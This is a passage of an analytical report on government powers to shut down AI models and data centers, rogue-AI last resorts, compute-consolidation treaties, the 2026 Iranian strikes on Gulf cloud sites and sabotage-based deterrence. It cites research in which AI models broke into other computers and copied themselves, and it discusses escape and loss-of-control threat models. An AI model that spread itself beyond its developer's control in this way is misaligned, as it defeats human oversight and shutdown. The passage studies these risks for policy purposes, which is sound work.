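It isn't clear how many hours the withdrawal took. Lieu's office gives no timeline, and Onwurah's speech shows only that the decision was public within four days. Under export law, the Commerce Department can immediately require a license for a particular export by sending the company a letter, as it did with some of Nvidia's chips in 2022. Anthropic presumably did the rest of the work in software.

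Anthropic had strong reasons to comply. Deliberate violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which threatens an executive far more than a fine the company can afford. The law also exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company has fewer ways to challenge an export order than it would have under the AI Kill Switch Act.

But the law suits this purpose poorly, and Lieu's office called its use awkward. The law restricts who may receive a technology. It doesn't directly forbid an American company from running a model for its American staff, and it doesn't require any data center to turn off its chips. Applying it to online use of a model is also open to legal challenge, because American rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips remotely. The withdrawal in June shows that the government can quickly remove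 a model from the market if the developer cooperates, but it is little evidence about whether the government could stop a model that has escaped its developer's control.

### Older American emergency laws

Several older laws give the federal government emergency powers over electricity, communications or industry. Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind, and their use against a data center would be largely untested.

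| Law | When it applies | What the government could do | Would the chips stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Order temporary changes in the generation and delivery of power | Probably not, since sites have generators |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president declares a grid security emergency, for example after a cyberattack | Order measures to protect the grid, for 15 days at a time | Possibly, if the order covers on-site power |
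| Communications Act, section 706 | War or a threat of war, in the case of wired networks | Close facilities for wire communication | No, but users could lose access |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A national emergency over a threat from abroad | Block dealings that involve foreign interests | Not directly |
| Defense Production Act | National defense needs | Put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Perhaps, by assigning the chips other work |

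During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used section 202(c) to let the Texas grid operator call on data centers' backup generators. This freed up grid power for other customers without requiring the computers to shut down.

Section 215A is more promising if an AI system is attacking the grid. The Energy Secretary's orders can bind owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure, and a gigawatt data center may count as a user. But the order would have to protect the grid, so the law would not apply if an AI system was stealing weights or attacking banks while the power supply was safe.

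State law may offer a more direct route. In Texas, the governor can declare a disaster over a "cybersecurity event" and can then commandeer private property if necessary to deal with the disaster, subject to compensation. The governor may therefore have a stronger legal basis for turning off Stargate Abilene than the president does. Shutting it down would not affect copies of a model in other states.

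A president might also order a shutdown without clear legal authority. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. An AI company given a similar order would probably obey first and sue later, especially if its own engineers were worried. But if the company had only hours to decide and believed the government was wrong, unclear law would give it a reason to wait.

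### The EU and China

The EU can force AI off its market but has no general power to close a data center because of an AI emergency. The AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose models and lets authorities withdraw access to a "high-risk" AI system in some circumstances. In *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, the British industry group NEPIC points out that this power to withdraw access is new, and that it's unclear how it would work against AI hosted outside the EU. National governments have their own emergency powers, which vary by country.

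China has broader powers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service for serious violations and arrange technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Its Cybersecurity Law also lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident.

Chinese authorities have also closed computing sites quickly. In June 2021, Sichuan province ordered 26 suspected cryptocurrency mines to shut within about two days and told power companies to stop supplying them. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 would provide for orders to power companies. However, the mines were much smaller than a frontier AI data center and had less backup power.

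## Copies outside the known sites

If governments switched off all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database at once, about 54 percent of the world's running AI chips, or roughly 20 million H100e, would stay on. A copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 H100e (eight Blackwell chips), so the remaining hardware could run around a million copies.

Most of those chips are not hidden. A government could send its order to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips, and reach much of the unmapped hardware without learning the addresses. It would have more trouble with the following:

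- Small commercial data centers, especially abroad, where the owner may have no reason to obey.
- Smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in China would be enough for about 33,000 copies.
- Private servers in companies, universities and homes, since a single server can hold a copy.

None of this hardware can run a model without its weights. For a closed model such as Claude, switching off the computers of the developer and its cloud partners should therefore shut it down, unless someone has stolen a copy or the model has sent one out itself. In an experiment described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), AI models broke into other computers and set up working copies of themselves. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found that neither of the two studies it reviewed showed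 a model sustaining this without human help against realistic obstacles.

### Weights that are already public

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and an ordinary external drive can hold even the best of these open-weight models. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once thousands of people have downloaded a model, it may be impossible to stop them all from running it. If only a limited group has the weights, the authorities might keep them from spreading further but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

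A government could still order cloud companies to stop serving an open-weight model and order download sites to remove it. Most casual users would lose access, but copies on private disks would be unaffected. The developer can't disable those copies either, because it has no connection to them.

A developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model, even one it had never released. Training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a rival government would have to trust the developer's claim.

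### Running a model and training its successor

A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, Barnett estimates. How long a smaller cluster would need for the training is a matter of arithmetic. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume that each H100 works at half its peak 8-bit speed:

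Training time = operations ÷ (number of H100e × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second × 0.5)

The table applies this to a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and to one of 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

| Cluster | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 200 years |
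| 100 H100e | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A hidden server room could therefore run an existing model for years but could not train one at the larger scale. A cluster of 10,000 H100e could complete that training in four months, but data centers of about that size start to be reliably identifiable in satellite images.

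This limit weakens as training methods improve. Barnett reports estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over four years, and at the fastest rate in less than 14 months. Sixteen H100s could then produce it in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

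The best-equipped developers would normally use the same improvements to stay ahead, so a small cluster still couldn't train a successor to the best model of its day. But a model can be dangerous without being the best. If designing a biological weapon takes a certain level of ability, the risk from small clusters depends on when they can train a model that reaches that level.

Switching off the large sites would slow this progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. The size of the slowdown would depend on the models still running. Barnett warns that a model capable of AI research could find better methods just by running. The gap between running and training might then close much faster than past trends suggest.

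### RAND's three last resorts

Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme options a government might consider if a dangerous system had already spread to hardware like this all over the world. The paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, was written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

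The study covers only measures that might have a global effect and that the United States might take alone at short notice. It assumes that the AI threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centers, although Vermeer says these are probably critical to any overall strategy.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** The United States could detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the resulting pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without doing it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows weakens it about tenfold. Large data centers may be particularly well shielded. Each detonation would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

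150 million km² × 0.10 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations

The pulse might cripple power grids even where it spared the computers, depriving people of the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. If the government knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would do far less harm. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

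An **internet shutdown** would aim to keep the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. It could be done by disrupting the routing of traffic, but that would require control of nearly all the big backbone networks at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses would be more practical, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for up to a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

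Physically disconnecting the internet looks infeasible because it has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, and many private and satellite links.

Even a successful internet shutdown would leave every existing copy of the AI running. People would have to find and delete the copies without the internet, while banks, factories and emergency services were losing systems they depend on.

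**Specialized AI.** The study describes two kinds of software that could fight the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue's copies. Both are speculative. A hunter would need enough independence to beat a capable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. An off switch built into the vermin would help with cleanup, but the rogue could exploit it. Specialized AI would do less damage than the other options, unless the hunter itself went rogue.

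The hunter's main advantage would be open access to entire data centers, while the rogue would have to run on whatever machines it could get. The hunter would lose that advantage if governments had already switched off every large site, so an emergency plan would have to specify which sites stay on.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to defeat an AI that has spread around the world. Specialized AI seems somewhat more promising, but nobody has built it. Planning with other countries would allow quick local and national responses instead of a single drastic global one. Above all, Vermeer argues, governments should prevent this situation. The study is preliminary and doesn't compare ways to do so.

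### A treaty to keep chips in few places

One preventive measure is to keep AI chips in a limited number of monitored places. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent chips over the internet instead. The chips would then stay in large data centers that governments can find.

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which believes that developers are on course to build superintelligent AI they can't control, with human extinction as a plausible result. The institute's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt that development, possibly for decades.

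The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would have banned the training of South Korea's A.X K1, which took about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

To enforce these limits, the treaty would require countries to put every cluster above 16 H100e into a declared site. The limit would also cover memory, so nobody could avoid it by choosing slow chips with a lot of memory. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. One of Nvidia's 72-chip racks is about 11 times the limit.

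Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and, if necessary, move them. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their existing owners, and keep running permitted models. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a declared site and use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic because, according to the draft's appendix, the smallest covered clusters are not expected to be registered until the second year. Registration is expected on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100e and by day 100 for those above 100 H100e.

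Inspectors would then monitor how the chips are used. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the operator had described them truthfully. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hamper the training of models far more than their use. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

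Finding undeclared chips would depend on sales records, national intelligence services and whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. A country suspected of hiding chips would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the United States and China had both agreed to the inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

In an emergency, such a system would provide much of what is missing today: a register of where the chips are, inspectors already on site, and possibly a way to disable chips remotely. But it would not eliminate the remaining copies. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could still run a trillion-parameter model.

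Scher and colleagues accept this for existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the treaty's limit and published the weights of many of them. The treaty would try to stop people from retraining these models on a large scale, but not from using them. It would therefore have to take effect before anyone trained a model that is dangerous just to run. Once such a model existed, Barnett argues, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult.

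### Objections to consolidation

No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with voluntary steps, such as sharing the locations of data centers.

A common objection to the treaty is that it would concentrate power. The United States and China would each have a veto over inspections and over changes to the training limits, and governments would keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. That reply will persuade only readers who expect such a system fairly soon, since others will see a definite increase in surveillance to guard against a speculative danger. Barnett's milder proposal has a similar drawback, because steering small buyers toward rented chips would strengthen the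 companies that already own most chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists less concentrated power as a possible benefit of training that no single company controls.

Another objection is that people would evade the rules. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a developer could exceed the treaty's training limit by spreading the work over many small clusters, although costs rise steeply toward frontier scale. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, recommends a registry of individual chips, memory limits and rewards for whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the more fundamental criticism that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, so nobody could govern it without controlling all distributed computing. This criticism is persuasive for running models, which small machines anywhere can do,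 but much weaker for frontier training, which still takes thousands of specialized chips. However, according to the same review, outsiders may become unable to detect such training within a decade.

A country could also break the treaty openly. At the speed assumed above, Colossus 2 could pass the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about 11 minutes and reach 10<sup>26</sup> in 19 hours, so other countries would have little time to respond if the host government expelled the inspectors. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more warning, perhaps a decade, but the world would lose whatever existing models do on those chips. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring.

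Consolidated sites are also easier to attack. The draft treaty treats this as an advantage, because a country may be less tempted to cheat if others can quickly disable its chips. But an enemy could also destroy a country's lawful AI services by attacking the same sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and recommends that the United States make its AI systems more resilient. Spare sites and backup copies would help those systems survive an attack, but they would also make a dangerous model harder to switch off. The treaty allows some compromise, since it sets no maximum number of sites and requires only that inspectors be able to monitor them all. A country could spread its chips over dozens of declared sites, so that no single strike would disable most of them.

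## Attacks on data centers so far

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Although Amazon had spread its cloud in the Persian Gulf over several sites, it told customers six months later that it could not recover some of their data.

Data centers had been targets before March 1. Microsoft reported in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a Ukrainian government data center. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a site linked to Russia's military, according to an analysis published by Georgia Tech. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the March 1 strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

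All three sites were general cloud data centers, which banks, shops and government agencies rent for ordinary computing. None was a frontier AI campus. The strikes are therefore good evidence of how cloud services fail in a war, but much weaker evidence of what would happen to a large training run.

### The strikes of March 1

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf countries that host American forces, hitting military bases as well as airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities. Before dawn on March 1, Shahed drones struck the two Emirati data centers directly. Debris from a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain, according to RUSI.

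The impacts caused only part of the harm. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that debris started fires and that firefighters shut off the power and the backup generators while they put out the fires. Fire suppression systems also caused water damage inside the buildings.

Amazon at first attributed the outage to connectivity and power problems, and later confirmed the drone strikes. The strikes disrupted about 60 of its cloud services in the region.

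### Why the backup design failed

Amazon's Emirati region has three availability zones. A customer that uses more than one can normally keep running if one fails, but the drones disabled two at once.

This design works well against accidents because they rarely happen in two places at the same time. Suppose each zone is out of action 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that at least two are out at any given moment is:

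3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is less than three hours a year, and real zones fail much less often than this. But the calculation is valid only if the zones fail independently, and in a war one attacker can make them all fail at once.

The surviving zone could not simply take over the other two zones' work. If three equal zones each run at half capacity, their combined work is 1.5 times what one zone can handle. Many databases also keep three copies of their data and accept a change only when at least two copies agree, so they stop accepting changes when two copies are gone.

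Two days after the strikes, Fortune (2026) reported that the disruption appeared to be local and limited, unlike earlier software faults at Amazon that had caused outages worldwide. Six weeks later, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026), written for the research firm TeleGeography, described widespread regional and global disruption. But the victims it names were all in the Gulf, including three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, an app for rides and food delivery. Fortune therefore seems to have been right that the disruption was local, but it was serious for people in the Emirates.

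Amazon advised customers to restore their systems in other regions from remote backups, which customers have to keep themselves. But banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside the country, and Christian writes that they could not legally restart abroad. The rules meant to keep data out of foreign hands also kept it within range of Iranian drones, which is a drawback for governments that want computing at home.

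About a week before Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that government data could move to the public cloud, and much of it soon left the country. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy.

### Later strikes

Iran went on to claim more attacks, some of which have little independent support:

| Date in 2026 | Reported target | Evidence |
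|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| March 11 | A Bank Sepah data center in Tehran | A press report, which attributed the missile to US or Israeli forces |
| April 1 | An Amazon facility in Bahrain | Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire |
| April 2 | An Oracle data center in Dubai | A claim in Iranian state media |
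| July | An Amazon data center in Bahrain | A claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guard |

Of the later attacks on American companies, the April 1 strike has the strongest evidence. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026) reported that the ministry had confirmed it. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. A second Amazon availability zone in Bahrain failed that month, which took the company's whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

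The July claim is much less well supported. A ceasefire was in effect at the end of April, but fighting later resumed. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports an Iranian statement that the attack was retaliation for American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page. The AWS region had already been offline for about three months, so customers would not have noticed whether it was attacked.

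### Recovery

On April 30 Amazon said restoring its cloud region in the UAE would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services there were still disrupted and that Amazon had suspended billing.

The latest detailed news came on September 15 and was worse than earlier reports. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes two notices from Amazon. In the Emirates, Amazon could not restore data stored only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two and on systems shared by all three. In Bahrain, it had lost everything stored only in that region, because the damage covered several zones and exceeded what the backup design could withstand.

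Amazon's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, and customers who moved their data out in between kept it. Amazon said most customers in the UAE and Bahrain regions had moved before the losses became permanent. It had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers in Bahrain had not moved in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

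Amazon has given no reopening date for either region. It is replacing equipment in the Emirates and has promised an update on that region "in the coming months". Its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a new 100 MW AI site in the Emirates takes 22 months from approval to first operation. A rebuild that started from nothing in March 2026 would therefore begin operating in early 2028, though repairs at a site that already has permits and a grid connection should be faster.

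The strikes barely affected Amazon as a company. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which brought its annualized revenue to a record high (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

### What Iran claimed, and what is established

The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. It also told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the data centers' role in enemy military and intelligence work, which, if true, means Iran didn't know that role when it attacked.

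RUSI judges it highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites on purpose. Iran's strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and the drones it used can hit a building as large as a data center. About ten days after the attacks, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The list is weaker evidence than the precision, because it could have been an explanation made up afterward. Iran's intention is less clear in Bahrain, where the drone came down near the data center.

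A deliberate strike does not show that the sites had any military use. The United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data inside the country or on military bases, so storing it at an Amazon site in the Gulf would have required special authorization. The legal journal Just Security, quoted in the Georgia Tech analysis, knew of none. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either enemy was using the buildings, and suggests that Iran instead wanted to scare off investors, disrupt daily life, and warn countries that help the US military.

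The Georgia Tech analysis goes further and suggests that the data centers may have been "targets of opportunity", hit because they were easy to hit. It counts four strikes on data centers by early April, out of thousands of launches. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that 150 ballistic missiles and 253 drones had got past the defenses by May 6. The four strikes are about 1 percent of that total. That doesn't look like a campaign against data centers, although nobody has published how many of the intercepted weapons were heading for one.

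The threats have since become more specific. On March 31 Iranian state media named a dozen American companies as targets, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta, Oracle and Nvidia, and the next strike in Bahrain came a day later. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight," according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

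In *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reported that analysts saw signs of a new kind of war. According to the Georgia Tech analysis, the nature of warfare has not changed significantly, since only a small share of the strikes on civilian targets hit data centers, but data centers are likely to be targets in future conflicts.

### When the law allows an attack

The law of armed conflict protects civilian objects, including data centers with only civilian customers. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a site becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most governments treat this definition as binding on everyone. The United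 States reads it more broadly than most, counting objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically.

Attacking a military objective may still be unlawful. The attacker must verify the target as far as feasible, and may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. RUSI says the benefit must exceed the harm, which is slightly stricter than the protocol's wording. If it is unclear whether a normally civilian building serves the military, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it doesn't.

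Shared use makes these rules harder to apply. Suppose an army runs its supply planning on 2 percent of a data center's servers, while banks, clinics and shops use the rest. The army's use may make the building a military objective. But if the army's software can restart in another region within minutes, the legal case for an attack is weaker, because the attacker gains almost nothing by destroying the building and the civilian customers may lose their services and data.

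An attacker usually can't make this calculation, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are or where each customer's work runs, and the work can move at any time. It is also unclear how much of the civilian harm counts, because lawyers disagree about whether lost data is damage to a civilian object. Deaths in a hospital whose systems fail are easier to include, provided the attacker could have foreseen them.

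By this standard, the March 1 strikes are hard to defend on the public evidence. Iran probably did not know of any military use, and RUSI notes that even American or Israeli military work at the sites wouldn't necessarily have justified the harm to civilians. Whether Iran had any right to use force on Emirati territory is a separate question.

The Georgia Tech analysis cites a *Jerusalem Post* report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11. Bank Sepah has absorbed several banks that belonged to Iran's armed forces, so an attacker could argue that the site supported the military, but ordinary Iranians also keep their money at the bank. Whether the strike was lawful depends on what the computers were doing and what the attacker knew about it, and neither is public.

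Soliman expects AI to make military and civilian data centers even harder to tell apart, because the same facility could train models for the battlefield and serve civilians. Destroying such a site may bring less military advantage than it appears to, because a finished model has copies elsewhere. The attack might delay the next model but would probably not disable the one soldiers already use.

Armies could reduce the danger to civilians by keeping their computing in separate buildings. Under the protocol, defenders should separate military objectives from civilians where feasible, and the American storage rule has roughly this effect.

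### What happened to the Gulf's AI plans

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the Gulf still has a chance of becoming a center for AI despite the strikes, which according to Soliman many commentators took as the end of that hope. The region still has what attracted the industry, in Soliman's view: government funds that can wait decades for a return, cheap energy, and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity between them.

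Location is the weakest of these arguments. Soliman puts the round-trip network delay from the Gulf to South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. The difference matters for spoken conversation but hardly for chatbots. The comparison with Taiwan, whose chip industry grew under a constant Chinese threat, is not very convincing either, because Taiwan's chipmakers were building in their home country, whereas an American cloud company can choose a safer site at home, such as Ohio.

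Money and energy are better reasons, and construction has continued. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus were complete, with 200 MW of capacity. If all 200 MW is IT power and the ratio of chips to power is the same as at Stargate Abilene, the buildings could hold about 250,000 H100e, which is the number Epoch AI had expected at the campus by the start of December. However, the finished buildings may not have their chips yet.

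The campus may also not yet have its main customer, OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the planned 5 gigawatts. In mid-September the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had paused its plan to rent space there after the damage to similar sites, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress".

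Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Emirates was revising its plan for a single campus of 26 square kilometers. Four of them said most of the capacity would probably go to a network of sites across the country instead. The first phase would go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

The state-backed Saudi company Humain says its plans for more than 6 gigawatts are on schedule, and in September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of Humain's new capacity is for an unnamed American customer. That is only about 4 percent of Colossus 2's power, but at least one American company still wants computing in the Gulf.

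Gulf governments are still building data centers, so the people who declared their plans dead did so too soon. But Soliman's claim that Iran's attempt to scare investors "did not work" goes too far, because the Gulf's American customers have been more careful, and Soliman concedes that some are waiting to see how the war ends.

### Attacks in peacetime

Violence against data centers outside war has been rare. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn, Virginia. He hoped to knock out about 70 percent of the internet, according to the US Justice Department. Someone who had seen Pendley's online posts alerted the FBI, and an undercover agent posing as an explosives dealer gave him harmless devices. Pendley pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

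The plan would have failed even with real explosives, because Amazon has many data centers in Northern Virginia, spread across several availability zones, an arrangement that handles the loss of one building well.

In 2026, a substation that serves a data center in Arizona was bombed. An attack like this can easily harm nearby residents instead of the data center, because the data center has backup power and most of the homes around it do not.

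Nearly all opposition to data centers is peaceful and goes through elections, permit hearings and lawsuits. Gliha and Freeman write that threats and arrests in some disputes have raised concerns about political violence.

### Protecting the sites

The Emirates is considering the most ambitious protective measures. Reuters' sources described drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and some underground construction. Officials were also considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The government has not announced any of these measures, and Reuters could not determine what they would cost or how long they would delay the project.

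Underground sites suit small archives better than gigawatt AI data centers, because all of a data center's heat has to reach the open air. This may be why officials are considering storing only the most sensitive data inside mountains.

Spreading the capacity over several sites is more practical. A signal could cross the Emirates by fiber in two or three milliseconds, so with enough fiber several sites could still train one model together. Dispersal would make oversight harder, though, because inspectors would have more sites to visit and an emergency shutdown would have to reach all of them.

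Governments that want air defense for data centers have to decide who should pay for it and what it should cover. Soliman writes that a government can either place interceptors around each large data center, which adds to the project's cost, or rely on the national system that already protects cities and power plants. Defending a whole country is usually more expensive than defending a few sites, but it protects people as well as computers. Soliman also asks whether a 50 MW site deserves the same protection as a 5 GW one. It probably doesn't, unless a hospital system or a payment network depends on it.

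Most governments do not know which essential services depend on which cloud buildings, according to RUSI, so they often can't tell which small sites are important. The EU, Britain and the United States treat data centers as critical or essential infrastructure, but that status doesn't determine whether the state or the owner must protect them from missiles.

For ordinary cloud customers, the most useful protection is a copy of their data in another country, perhaps with a second cloud company. This costs more, and some customers would need a change in the law first, but it saved most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf. By Soliman's figures, air defenses stopped about 95 percent of Iran's drones, but Amazon still lost a whole cloud region and part of another.

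## Sabotage as a deterrent between states

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the claim that states will deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that if only one country had AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, it might build weapons no other country could resist, or it might lose control of the AI. Its rivals would be in danger either way, so they would disable the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage should deter governments from trying.

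The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation, but under MAIM a state would attack preemptively. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear program. A government would start with covert interference and could move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers, giving the rival several chances to back down. Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf as wartime retaliation, not to hold back an AI project, so those strikes did not test MAIM.

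Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates two claims that the debate often mixes up. One is a prediction that states will behave this way, and the other is a recommendation that they should. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
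|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but the six-month delay is a useful standard for judging what an attack on data centers could achieve.

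The threat of sabotage works only if a government can see its rival's project, reach the sites and do lasting damage, and if both sides have a similar idea of what would provoke an attack.

### Seeing the project

The largest American campuses are easy to find, but satellite images can't show whether one is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that chips and buildings are also a poor measure of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as another data center campus. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials, partly because the company had used much less hardware than American developers. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national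 cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new training method and fail to act.

Spies inside AI companies could gather more information than satellites can, but a spy who watches for superintelligence can also steal the research that leads to it. Each side would therefore have good reason to hide its work and spread false information about it.

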